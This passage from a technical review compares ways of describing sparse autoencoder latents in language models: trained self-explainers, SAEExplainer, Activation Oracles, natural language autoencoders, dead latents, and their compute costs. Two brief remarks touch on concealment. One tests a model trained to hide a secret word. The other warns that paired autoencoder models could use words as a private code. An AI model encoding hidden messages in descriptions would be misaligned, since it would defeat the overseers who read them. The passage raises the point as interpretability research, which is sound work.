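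| Meng and colleagues | Added to the end of the prompt, at the latent's own layer | Only the layers after the insertion | Filtered labels |
| *SAEExplainer* | Added to a placeholder after the second layer | Small additions to the weights | Labels, then measured activations |

### Learning from labels

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trains Llama 3.1 8B to describe latents from dictionaries of its own residual stream. It inserts each latent's decoder vector into a question about the vector's meaning and trains the model to answer with the latent's label. It then tests the model on 1,550 latents held out of training, 50 from each of 31 layers.

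GPT-4.1 mini rated how similar each answer was to the Neuronpedia label. The researchers also calculated a simulation score, but they defined activation as the dot product of the residual stream with the inserted vector, so the encoder vector played no part. Both scores are out of 100:

| Source of the description | Similarity to label | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
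| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, aligned start | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, random start | 63.9 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the nearest training latent | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The latent's own Neuronpedia label | 100 | 43.3 |

The nearest-latent baseline copies the label of the training latent with the most similar vector. The trained model beats it by 18 points on similarity, so it must have learned to do more than copy labels from similar latents. It also beats untrained self-explanation by 36 points, even though the untrained model was scored only on its best answer across five injection scales.

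On simulation, the untrained model does better than the nearest label and is only 9 points behind the trained model. Simulation and similarity scores aren't directly comparable, but the change in ranking suggests that the similarity judge gives higher scores to answers that look like Neuronpedia labels. A copied label has the right style and often a related subject, while an untrained model may express the right concept as a dictionary definition. The explainer is probably learning, in part, how labels are written.

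The trained explainer's descriptions also score slightly higher on simulation than the labels it learned from. This is possible because the errors in many labels don't follow a pattern, and the explainer learns what the good labels have in common. For example, one latent is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its label mentions technical terms for computational processes, while the explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". The researchers also read 100 answers that had received a similarity of zero. They attributed about 28 to mistakes by the explainer, about 44 to poor labels, and the rest to judging errors or latents that activate too rarely to characterise.

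The full training set has roughly 130,000 labels per layer, which covers nearly the whole dictionary and would leave few latents to explain, so the results with fewer labels are more relevant in practice. With 1,024 labels per layer, the model reached 71% of its final similarity score (about 54) and 80% of its final simulation score (about 36). That simulation score only matched the one for the untrained model's best answers.

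### Does a model explain itself best?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* argues that models have "privileged access" to their own internals, meaning that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it. Llama 3.1 8B is better than Qwen3 8B at explaining Llama 3.1 8B, and on label similarity it also beats the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

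However, the two models most closely related to Llama 3.1 8B match it on similarity. Among explainers trained for Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B scored 57, Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34. The Gemma result contradicts the literal claim that a model explains itself best. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that an explainer should be closely related to the model it explains.

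The researchers' account is consistent with this explanation. They ran the same text through each explainer and Llama 3.1 8B and compared their residual streams. The similarity was 97% for Llama 3 8B, 85% for the instruction-tuned version, 21% for the 70B model and close to zero for Qwen. The models most similar to Llama 3.1 8B generally gave the best explanations.

The 70B model provides a more direct test. Its residual stream is wider, so it needs a matrix to convert the vectors. It scored 64 on similarity with a random starting matrix, and 74 when the matrix was first fitted to align the two models' activations on ordinary text. The explainer and the labels were the same in both cases, so the gain must come from the alignment.

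A model may therefore explain its own vectors well simply because it doesn't have to map them from another model's representation space. With 1,024 labels per layer, Qwen's similarity score was about 25 points, or 35% of the 70 it reached with the full set. We would expect this if Qwen first had to learn how Llama's directions correspond to its own. These results can be explained without assuming that the explainer has any insight into its own workings.

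### Training only the later layers

Meng and colleagues insert each vector at the layer that its dictionary decomposes, using this rule:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at one of the last four tokens of the prompt, *n̄* is its average length over those tokens, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the decoder vector. The injection strength *α* is normally 0.2. At that strength, if the average length is 100, the rule adds a vector of length 20, whatever the length of the latent's decoder vector.

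The prompt is always the same and ends with "The target concept is:". The researchers train the layers after the insertion point to complete the prompt with the latent's label. They freeze the earlier layers so that directions at that point keep the meaning they had when the autoencoder learned them.

Their main explainer is Gemma 3 27B with latents from layer 16. On 1,000 held-out latents, reference agreement rises with the number of training labels:

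| Training labels | Reference agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 1,500 labels. The starting point of 1.6% understates what untrained models can do, because the untrained model got the vector at one fixed strength in the middle of the network. Kharlapenko and colleagues reached about 50% agreement without any training by inserting vectors early and trying 32 scales. The two methods can't be ranked from these figures because the models, latents and judges differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit of training is making a single insertion point and strength work reliably. When Meng and colleagues retrained the explainer with strengths from 0.1 to 1, agreement stayed between 50% and 54%, and it fell to 19% only at 0.01.

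Training may also help with latents for spelling. Kharlapenko and colleagues' model, which wasn't fine-tuned to explain latents, gave definitions of charity and charm for a latent for words beginning with "Char". Meng and colleagues' explainer described a latent for words beginning with "gu", such as "guarana" and "gucci", as "gu- prefix". For a latent that is active on "forever", it wrote "forever", which is more exact than Neuronpedia's "lasting, enduring, eternal states". These are examples the researchers selected, so they don't show how often the explainer is this precise.

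Agreement is lower for latents from later layers. With 12,000 labels, the 27B explainer scored 48% at layer 16, about 40% at layers 31 and 40, and 25% at layer 53. In the 1B model, agreement fell from 20% at layer 7 to 4% at layer 22.

One possible reason is that the vectors are inserted late, which also makes untrained self-explanation worse. Another is that late latents are harder to describe. The results of *SAEExplainer*, which inserts every vector after the second layer, favour the first explanation. In Gemma 2 9B, its input score stayed above 80% for latents at 70% and 90% of the model's depth, although its output score was lowest at 90%. Vocabulary projection tends to work best on late latents, so it could be a useful supplement for them.

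**Other dictionaries and models.** The same 27B explainer reached 64% agreement on a smaller dictionary for layer 16 that it had never seen, so a researcher who trains another autoencoder on the same layer may not need new labels. The result doesn't show that the explainer does better on the new dictionary than on its own, since the test latents are different.

To explain latents from smaller models with the 27B explainer, Meng and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the 27B model's residual stream from the smaller model's on the same text. Fitting the map requires ordinary text but no labels. For latents from the 1B model, the 27B explainer reached 18.2% agreement, compared with 17.6% for an explainer trained from the 1B model. For latents from the 4B model, it reached 33%, compared with 38% for an explainer trained from the 4B model. A larger model from the same family can therefore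 explain latents about as well as the model they come from if the vectors are aligned, which is further evidence against a strong form of privileged access.

When the researchers inserted two decoder vectors at half strength each, the explainer often merged their meanings. A latent for love and enthusiasm and another for coffee produced "love of coffee", and latents for rivers and for overflowing produced "river overflow".

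When a vector was reversed, the explainer gave a related meaning instead of an opposite one. It described two latents as "lessons learned" and "lessons", and described the reverse of each as "lesson plan", although the two latents' vectors were nearly perpendicular. Such answers are hard to check because a latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder never writes a reversed decoder vector and no activating text exists to compare with the description. These hand-picked cases show that the explainer responds to changes in the vector, but not how accurate its responses are.

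### Rewarding descriptions that activate the latent

An explainer trained only on labels gets no credit for a description that is better than the label. *SAEExplainer* addresses this by testing descriptions on the latent itself. It inserts vectors using a rule from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, which adds the vector after the second layer, scaled to the length of the residual stream at that position. For Gemma 2 9B, the training works as follows:

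1. The researchers train the instruction-tuned version of the model on Neuronpedia's labels for 10,000 latents.
2. For each of 5,000 other latents, this explainer writes six candidate descriptions.
3. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each description, and the researchers record the latent's highest activation on any of them.
4. They pair the best description with a plausible but weaker one, usually the best of those that score at least 15% lower.
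5. They train the explainer with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better description in each pair more likely relative to the weaker one.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 with the improved explainer.

They skip latents for which no description produces a strong activation, or for which all six do about equally well.

The table compares the result with labels based on activating text and with an Activation Oracle, the kind of general-purpose explainer Karvonen and colleagues developed. Each cell gives the generation, input and output scores as percentages, for 300 held-out latents per layer. A text counts towards the generation score only if it activates the latent to at least half the highest activation Neuronpedia has recorded for it.

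| Model and layer | SAEExplainer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels | GPT-5 labels | Default labels | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 46 / 77 / 71 | 40 / 71 / 63 | 39 / 77 / 63 | 21 / 63 / 63 | 20 / 59 / 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 55 / 84 / 72 | 49 / 86 / 63 | 49 / 86 / 64 | 28 / 70 / 57 | 27 / 65 / 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 58 / 68 / 76 | 56 / 61 / 72 | 54 / 63 / 70 | 34 / 49 / 69 | 31 / 42 / 71 |
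| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 52 / 78 / 77 | 50 / 75 / 73 | 47 / 77 / 76 | 28 / 56 / 69 | 22 / 51 / 70 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 10 | 54 / 83 / 68 | 44 / 73 / 62 | 35 / 73 / 62 | 38 / 67 / 64 | 30 / 55 / 61 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 22 | 27 / 51 / 38 | 19 / 42 / 39 | 19 / 47 / 40 | 16 / 38 / 33 | 10 / 27 / 35 |

SAEExplainer has the highest generation score in every row. It scores lower than both stronger sets of labels, by two points or less, on the input score at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and on the output score at layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B. It also does worse in two comparisons on a measure that isn't in the table, the latent's average activation on texts written not to activate it, where lower is better. This average was 1.19 for SAEExplainer and 0.99 for the Claude labels at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and 0.09 for SAEExplainer and 0.04 for the GPT-5 labels at layer 25 of Llama. These differences are tiny compared with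 SAEExplainer's averages of 75 and 9 on texts written to activate the latents.

The fine-tuned model's lead over the best labels is less certain than its lead over the default ones. At layer 15 of Llama, the researchers estimate that it beats GPT-5 by 5.9 points on the generation score, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 9.7. But this estimate uses a GPT-5 score of 52.5%, while their main results list 54.5%, which would reduce the lead to about 4 points. On the output score at that layer, the lead is 6 points, with a confidence interval that starts at zero.

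A small human test gave a similar result. Three people read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the latent. Out of 50 latents, they averaged 43.7 correct with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31 with the default labels. Guessing would average 25. The human test is useful evidence because the generation test resembles the reward used in training, although the two use different prompts.

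The descriptions tend to become more specific during training. One description began as "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the texts written from it activated the latent. After the first round of training, it named the opening tag for a table footnote, which was also wrong. After the second, it named the tags for superscript, and every text activated the latent. Among pairs of latents with very different decoder vectors, the explainer gave unusually similar descriptions to only 3.7%, compared with 15.9% for the default labels and 6.7% for Claude's descriptions.

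However, the reward depends on the highest activation in four texts, so a description can score well by listing words that trigger the latent. For a latent related to the programming language Dart, the final description names a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. One text written from it packed nearly all of these into a sentence and reached an activation of 136, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 81. Someone who wants to know when the latent activates in normal code might prefer a description of what these terms have in common. The reward also doesn't penalise a description that covers only one of a latent's several triggers.

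### Explainers trained on whole activations

Karvonen and colleagues trained a model to answer any question about an activation, using about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the tokens before or after the activations. In one test, it had to find a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never say. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the other model's internals.

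The insertion rule works with vectors from any source, including dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding descriptions of about 45,000 Qwen3 8B latents to the training data, but left the descriptions out because the results were mixed and "did not justify the added complexity".

*SAEExplainer* tests Activation Oracles on decoder vectors. They score close to the default labels in several cases but well below the specialised explainer. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Gemma 2 9B but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 27B, so the scores for those two models presumably come from oracles trained separately.

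Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to train explainers without labels in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In principle, the same training could work for decoder vectors, but these models learn from whole activations, so it is unclear how well they would describe a decoder vector.

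An accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two models could use words as a private code. Before reinforcement learning, the training uses Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. In an experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these guesses with implausible ones. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as the normal version, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The starting guesses therefore act as a kind of label, even though the reward doesn't use them.

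### Training and testing on the same kind of label

All three specialised explainers take only the decoder vector as input, but their training labels summarise activating text, so training rewards them for describing what a latent detects. For the war latent, a label like "competitive business text" would make the explainer less likely to answer "war". An explainer that fits such labels well could become better at predicting when latents are active but worse at predicting the effects of steering with them.

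An explainer fine-tuned on thousands of labels tends to average out their random errors but learn their systematic ones. If the labels often describe a latent for one programming library as "technical terms", the explainer will learn to do the same. Agreement with the reference labels can't reveal this problem, because they come from the same source as the training data. The judge will mark the copied error as correct, which raises the explainer's score.

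The result also depends on how strict the judge is. Meng and colleagues count two descriptions as agreeing if one is broader than the other or if they have a strong direct association. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses a graded scale on which "dogs and cats" would get a low mark against "farm animals". Meng and colleagues' 52% therefore can't be compared with the other paper's 76.

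Rewards based on activations avoid this circularity and, like the generation score, don't need a corpus. But they measure only what activates the latent. In one *SAEExplainer* experiment, with Llama, the first round of preference training raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5. In another, with Gemma 2 9B, increasing the number of candidate descriptions from two to ten raised the generation score but lowered the output score. *SAEExplainer* doesn't compare its explainer with vocabulary projection, so it doesn't show which is better for steering. A reward based on steered text might make the explainer's descriptions more useful for steering.

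### Does the explainer describe the vector or its own knowledge?

Li and colleagues, who found that explainers often draw on their own knowledge, also tested an explainer fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of invented people, each with a made-up country, favourite food and so on, and took activations from the model as it processed questions about them. Given these activations, the explainer got none of the made-up facts right.

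They then trained the explainer on such biographies too, using a version with more people and at most ten options per fact. It now answered 15 to 33% of questions correctly, depending on the type of fact. However, its accuracy was slightly higher on average, at 12 to 45%, when the researchers gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on the biographies. The explainer evidently recognised the person from the activation and answered from its own memory.

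In a different task from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Qwen3 8B served as an explainer and predicted how replacing one of a model's activations would change that model's output. It was exactly right 64% of the time. When trained without the replacement activation, it was still right 60% of the time, because it could work out most answers from the text in the prompt.

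Decoder vectors leave less room for this. The explainer has no text to work from, and Meng and colleagues' prompt is identical for every latent, so anything specific to a latent has to come from its vector. The prompts in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* include the layer number, but removing it or giving a false one left about three-quarters of the words in the answers unchanged. An explainer that ignored the vector would be very unlikely to agree with half the labels in a varied dictionary.

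The explainer can still add details to a concept it has identified correctly, and a generation test won't always expose them. One of the final descriptions in *SAEExplainer* is about shipbuilding, "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy", and all ten texts written from it activated the latent. A latent that responds to warships in general might also have activated on all ten, so the perfect score doesn't establish whether the Royal Navy detail came from the vector or from the explainer's knowledge of ships. Testing the latent on texts about other navies would help to settle this.

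## Which latents does each approach leave unexplained?

Corpus search can't explain latents that are rarely or never active on the text it searches. In some dictionaries, more than a quarter of latents are never active on that text. Methods that start from the decoder vector can produce a description for every latent, but they do poorly when no word expresses the latent's role. Their performance on rare latents is mostly unknown, because the published tests mainly use latents that already have labels from activating text.

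### Rare and dead latents

Suppose a latent is active on one token in 100 million. A billion tokens of text would contain about ten examples of it, and finding the 40 passages that Paulo and colleagues show their explainer would take about 4 billion. Most searches use far less text:

| Text searched | Tokens | Expected activations | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's 25,000 passages of 128 tokens | 3.2 million | 0.03 | 97% |
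| Paulo and colleagues' sample | 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| A much larger search | 1 billion | 10 | 0.005% |

The last column assumes that the latent is equally likely to activate on any token. Real activations tend to cluster in a few documents, which makes it easier to miss all of them.

A latent this rare can still represent something. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, so such a latent would have been active about 40 to 160 times during training. They also found that latents become rarer as dictionaries grow, with most shifting towards lower frequencies when a dictionary was widened from 16,000 to 524,000 latents. Activation examples are therefore hardest to find for the largest dictionaries.

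*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a definition of a dead latent as one that does not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that definition, the latent in the table would count as dead in nine out of ten such samples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the latents in some Gemma 2 dictionaries are dead. That figure includes both latents that the sample missed by chance and latents that no realistic text would activate.

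### Can promoted tokens revive a dead latent?

To separate the two kinds, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia lists as dead. They spread the sample evenly across layers, and between dictionaries for the residual stream and for feed-forward layers. For each latent, they did the following:

1. They described the latent using vocabulary projection and TokenChange.
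2. Gemini wrote 150 sentences that should activate it, based on the descriptions.
3. They made about 1,450 more prompts by combining tokens from the two methods' lists at random. These prompts contained between 1 and 32 tokens after the start token, the marker that begins every text.
4. They ran all the prompts and counted the latent as revived if any of them activated it.

They revived 62% of the residual stream latents (491) and 9.1% of the feed-forward ones (85). The 62% figure implies a total of about 790 residual stream latents, but half of 1,850 is 925, which would make the share 53%. Either way, many latents that looked dead on Neuronpedia's sample do activate on some input.

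Most of the revivals (73%) came from a prompt with only the start token and one token from the lists. With about 1,600 attempts per latent, some would probably succeed by chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report trying the same number of random tokens, so it's unclear whether the lists helped. They also don't report how strong the activations were, so a revived latent may have been only barely active.

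The short prompts create another difficulty. Lieberum and colleagues left the start token out of their training data, so a latent's activation there may mean nothing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes latents that activate orders of magnitude more strongly on the start token than on normal text. In a model that processes text from left to right, activation at the start token doesn't depend on what follows, so a latent active there would pass with any prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't say whether they excluded that position. Even the next token is unusual, because it has no earlier words to give it context.

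Promoted tokens should do better than random ones, at least for the residual stream. Gemma 2's input and output embeddings are tied, and Liu and Deng found that encoder and decoder vectors in its dictionaries are closely aligned. A token that a latent promotes therefore enters the residual stream as a vector pointing roughly along the latent's encoder vector, which tends to activate the latent. A feed-forward dictionary reads only the output of one layer, which doesn't include the token's own vector, and this may be why so few of those latents revived. If this explanation is right, the method would work less well in Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings aren't tied.

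Because of the same alignment, a latent can be revived without having a meaning. Lieberum and colleagues initialize each decoder vector randomly and copy it to the encoder. Training changes a decoder vector only when its latent is active, so a latent that stopped activating early could keep encoder and decoder vectors that are similar and nearly random. Some tokens would lie close to these vectors by chance and might activate the latent.

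Gemini's sentences are a better test of the descriptions because they resemble real text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that these sentences revived 70 latents, about 4% of the sample. One was the latent for games and players in layer 23, which activated on a line about player agency and branching narratives. When they steered the model with it, all six of the texts they show concerned games or playing, so the description seems right for both the latent's inputs and its outputs. For most of the other revived latents, the experiment shows that some input activates them but not that their descriptions are correct.

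### Latents that no word describes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can describe only what tokens can express, and they give positional latents as an example of what the methods miss. A latent that tracks position in the text may not promote any particular words. Grammatical latents are less of a problem, but an explainer that looks for a shared theme could still miss what their top tokens have in common. For example, it might not identify "are", "were" and "have" as plural verbs. Self-explanation has a similar bias towards meaning, as with the "Char" latent.

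Latents that act through attention are even harder to explain. Besides the latents that direct attention to a few others, Liu and Deng identified "key hubs", which draw attention from other positions. When they removed a key hub at one token, later tokens' attention to that token typically changed 9 to 37 times as much as when they removed a comparison latent. The text that activates a key hub would show where it is active but not that it attracts attention, and the tokens it promotes might be meaningless. To describe its role, an explainer would need to know which latents attend to it.

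Some latents are hard to explain from activation examples because they activate on almost any text, rather than too rarely. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* lists several that are active on more than 90% of tokens. The passages a corpus search finds for these have little in common. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that frequently active latents often have real functions. In the last layers, these functions mostly concern the output, so the tokens a latent promotes could help explain it.

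Sun and colleagues also found that these latents tend to form pairs with opposite directions, so one latent promotes roughly the tokens that its partner suppresses. An explainer that gets the promoted and suppressed tokens in one unlabelled list, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' version of vocabulary projection, would get nearly the same list for both latents and couldn't tell them apart.

Finally, when a latent's trigger differs from its effect, as with the war latent, vector methods can leave the trigger unexplained.

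### Which latents the tests include

Published scores cover a favourable selection of latents. Before training their explainer, Meng and colleagues read the activating passages of 200 random latents from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, in a dictionary of 262,000:

| What they found | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the passages | 155 | 77.5% |
| A coherent pattern but an inaccurate Neuronpedia label | 22 | 11% |
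| A coherent pattern and an accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |

They therefore had a language model filter the latents for both training and testing. To qualify, a latent needs at least 4 out of 5 for both the consistency of its passages and the precision of its label, and the label must fit at least seven of eight passages.

Meng and colleagues don't give the filter's pass rate, but the sizes of their training sets allow an estimate. For each dictionary, they set aside 2,200 latents for testing and used the largest of three training set sizes that the remaining latents could fill. Layer 31 had enough latents for the set of 12,000 but not the set of 24,000, so between 14,200 and 26,200 passed the filter. That is 5 to 10% of the dictionary, assuming they screened all of it. In layer 16, at least 50,200 latents passed, or 19%.

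The explainer's scores apply only to latents that pass this filter, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that it can describe 40% of the dictionary. Among 1,000 random latents from layer 31, about 115 would have a coherent pattern and an accurate label. Agreement with the labels at that layer was about 40%, so the explainer would match roughly 45 of them. The other 885 have no reliable label, so its descriptions of them could be right or wrong. The filter is still reasonable, because comparing descriptions with bad labels would be uninformative.

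Accuracy also varies among latents with perfect scores for consistency and precision. Meng and colleagues made two test sets of such latents. The layer 16 explainer's agreement was 80.5% on latents from the start of the dictionary and 56% on latents from the whole dictionary. Training prioritizes the latents at the start, which may represent more general or common concepts. If so, accuracy could be even lower for rare latents.

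Other studies also depend on existing labels. For example, Pepper and colleagues tested their adapters only on latents that were already labeled. Automatic labeling requires passages that activate the latent, so such a test would almost never include a latent that is active once in 100 million tokens. Its decoder vector may also be less reliable, because training rarely adjusted it.

Even among labelled latents, many remain unexplained. Pepper and colleagues measured coverage, the share of latents that activate on at least one of the texts written from six candidate descriptions:

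| Source of the descriptions | Llama Scope latents | Goodfire latents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained self-explanation | 49% | 69% |
| Existing labels | 66% | 87% |
| Existing labels and five paraphrases | 68% | 90% |
| Best trained adapter | 69% | 88% |

Llama Scope is a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, and the other latents come from the interpretability company Goodfire. On Llama Scope, both the labels and the best adapter fail on about a third of latents. The averages don't show whether these are the same latents. If they are, some may need a context that short written texts rarely provide. Otherwise, combining the methods would explain more latents.

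### One description for many latents

A description can be true of a latent without distinguishing it from other latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents in 18 layers.

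McCann measures how much the labels narrow down the choice of latent:

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here *N* is the number of latents and *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number with label *a*. The first term is the number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, needed to pick out one latent. The sum is the average number still needed after reading its label. With eight latents, picking one takes 3 bits. If four of them share a label and the other four each have a label of their own, half the latents need 2 more bits and half need none. That averages 1 bit, so the labels provide 2 of the 3 bits.

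For the 722 latents, the labels provide 6.65 of 9.5 bits. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

This probably overstates the problem for dictionaries in general. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels mention singular or plural, so the experts evidently concentrated on grammar instead of sampling at random. More than half of the repeated labels also cover several layers, and anyone using a latent knows its layer. Repeats within a layer are more serious. For example, ten latents in one layer have the label "she", so someone who wants to steer with one of them can't choose from the label alone. McCann expects automatic labels to repeat even more often but didn't measure them.

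Detection scores don't reveal when latents share a label, because two latents that are active on the same passages and have the same description get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares a latent with its neighbours, the other latents that are active on similar text. The judge sees one passage that activates only the latent and one that activates only a neighbour, and uses the description to decide which is which. A description that fits both latents equally well would score about 50%. McCann estimates that discrimination scoring would take about 32 times as many judgements as detection and reports no results from it. The method also needs activating text for both latents.

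Explaining from the vector could help distinguish latents with similar top passages, because their decoder vectors can be quite different. *SAEExplainer*'s descriptions were less repetitive than the default labels, but its training rewarded descriptions that activated the latent, so the improvement may not come from using the vector.

Pepper and colleagues tested this more directly, though on a different kind of vector. They took activations from prompts about Wikipedia topics, subtracted the average, and checked whether the description of each resulting vector was closest to the right topic. An adapter trained on such vectors succeeded 94% of the time, versus 1% for untrained self-explanation. Adapters trained on dictionary labels reached at most 9%. A description from a vector can therefore be very specific, but an adapter trained on short, general labels may not learn to write such specific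 descriptions.

Meng and colleagues' explainer has the same limitation. It described one latent as "accessing information or services" and another as "more information", although their decoder vectors were almost perpendicular. Its descriptions can be at most 15 tokens long. Reference agreement also counts a broader description as a match, so the test doesn't reward the explainer for distinguishing similar latents.

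Describing both what activates a latent and how it affects the output may distinguish latents better than changing the evidence used to write a single short label. According to the experts' notes, some of the "plural nouns" latents are active in algebra or scientific writing, and others predict words such as "are" and "were".

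## What does it cost to explain a million latents each way?

For a small model, writing a million descriptions with a cheap explainer costs roughly $50 to $200 at late 2026 prices, whichever method is used. Testing the descriptions often costs more than writing them. The methods differ more in how much computation they need in the studied model. Vocabulary projection needs almost none, while TokenChange and self-explanation can need as much as a search through a billion tokens of text.

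### Shared and per-latent costs

The cost of explaining *n* latents has three parts:

$$\text{total} = C + n\,(m + e)$$

*C* is the cost of the corpus pass, which all the latents share. For each latent, *m* is the work required in the studied model, such as a steered run, and *e* is the price of one call to the explainer. Neither *m* nor *e* falls as the dictionary grows.

| Method | Corpus pass | Work per latent in the studied model | Explainer call |
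|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | Yes | None | Yes |
| Projection | No | One matrix multiplication | Yes |
| TokenChange | No | A steered run on 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Self-explanation | No | A prompt and an answer at each injection scale | No |

Projection needs no corpus pass, but it still needs an explainer to summarise the token list. Self-explanation needs neither, because the studied model writes the description itself, but the whole cost is then in *m*.

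### A worked example

Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of width 2,304, a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and about 2 billion parameters apart from its token matrix. The estimates in this example are calculated from those dimensions and are not published measurements. They assume two operations per parameter for each token, and an accelerator that sustains 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

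Projection computes 256,000 scores per latent, each from 2,304 multiplications and about as many additions. That is 1.2 billion operations per latent and about 10<sup>15</sup> for a million, which takes 12 seconds.

In a corpus pass, running the model's layers takes about 4 billion operations per token. Comparing the residual stream with a million encoder vectors takes another 4.6 billion, so applying the dictionary takes slightly more computation than running the model. This is true whether the million latents belong to one dictionary or to sixty smaller ones.

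TokenChange runs 32 prompts of 32 tokens for each latent. For a million latents, that is about a billion tokens, the same as one pass over a billion-token corpus. Self-explanation processes about two billion tokens, because it runs each latent at 32 injection scales with about 60 tokens of prompt and answer at each. Both methods also use the unembedding, which brings the compute to 5.2 billion operations per token.

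The explainer column below assumes $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists this rate for Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. EleutherAI measured about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per latent for descriptions from activating text. Token lists are shorter, so the table assumes 450 input tokens for projection and 300 for TokenChange.

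| Method | Operations | Accelerator time | Accelerator cost | Explainer calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text, 10 million tokens | 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 14 minutes | $0.50 | $111 |
| Activating text, 1 billion tokens | 8.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 24 hours | $48 | $111 |
| Projection | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 12 seconds | Under 1 cent | $60 |
| TokenChange | 5.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 15 hours | $30 | $45 |
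| Self-explanation, 32 scales | 1.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 28 hours | $55 | None |

The time estimate for self-explanation is probably too low, because models use hardware less efficiently when generating text than when processing input. Pepper and colleagues say that 3.2 million self-explanations from Llama 3.1 8B take about 12 GPU-hours. At that rate, 32 million would take 120 GPU-hours, or about 40 with a model a third of the size.

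Researchers can reduce most of these figures. Steering with a latent leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so TokenChange can store their results from the unsteered run and repeat only the later layers. If the latents are spread evenly over the model's depth, this cuts the 15 hours to about 9. TokenChange also uses only the average change in each logit, so averaging the final vectors and applying the unembedding once per latent would bring the time below 6 hours. However, Gemma 2 compresses its logits after the unembedding, so this would measure the change before compression.

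The Jacobian lens saves more computation because it replaces the later layers with one averaged matrix per layer. Each matrix only has to be computed once, and each latent then takes only about 1% more computation than projection.

Rerunning only the later layers saves little computation in self-explanation, because the vector is inserted near the start of the model. But Kharlapenko and colleagues' composite measure needs only the prompt and the probabilities for the first word of the answer, so a researcher can compute it at all 32 scales and generate only the best three answers. If half of the 60 tokens are prompt, this nearly halves the number of tokens and removes most of the generation, which is the slow part.

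The computation required depends as much on the number of latents as on the method. TokenChange processes 1,024 tokens per latent, so if we ignore encoding, it takes less computation than a 10-million-token corpus pass only for fewer than about 10,000 latents. For self-explanation at 32 scales, the break-even point is about 5,000 latents. Skipping the corpus therefore saves a lot of computation for someone who wants to understand a few dozen latents that matter in one experiment. For someone labelling a whole dictionary, it saves computation only if they use projection or the corpus would be very large.

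Model size also affects whether the accelerator or the explainer calls cost more. In Gemma 2 27B, each token takes about 13 times as much computation in the layers, so a billion-token corpus pass would take about a week on the same accelerator and self-explanation about 12 days. Projection would take under half a minute. The explainer calls would cost the same as before, so the accelerator would become the larger expense for every method except projection and a small corpus search.

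### The claim of two inference passes

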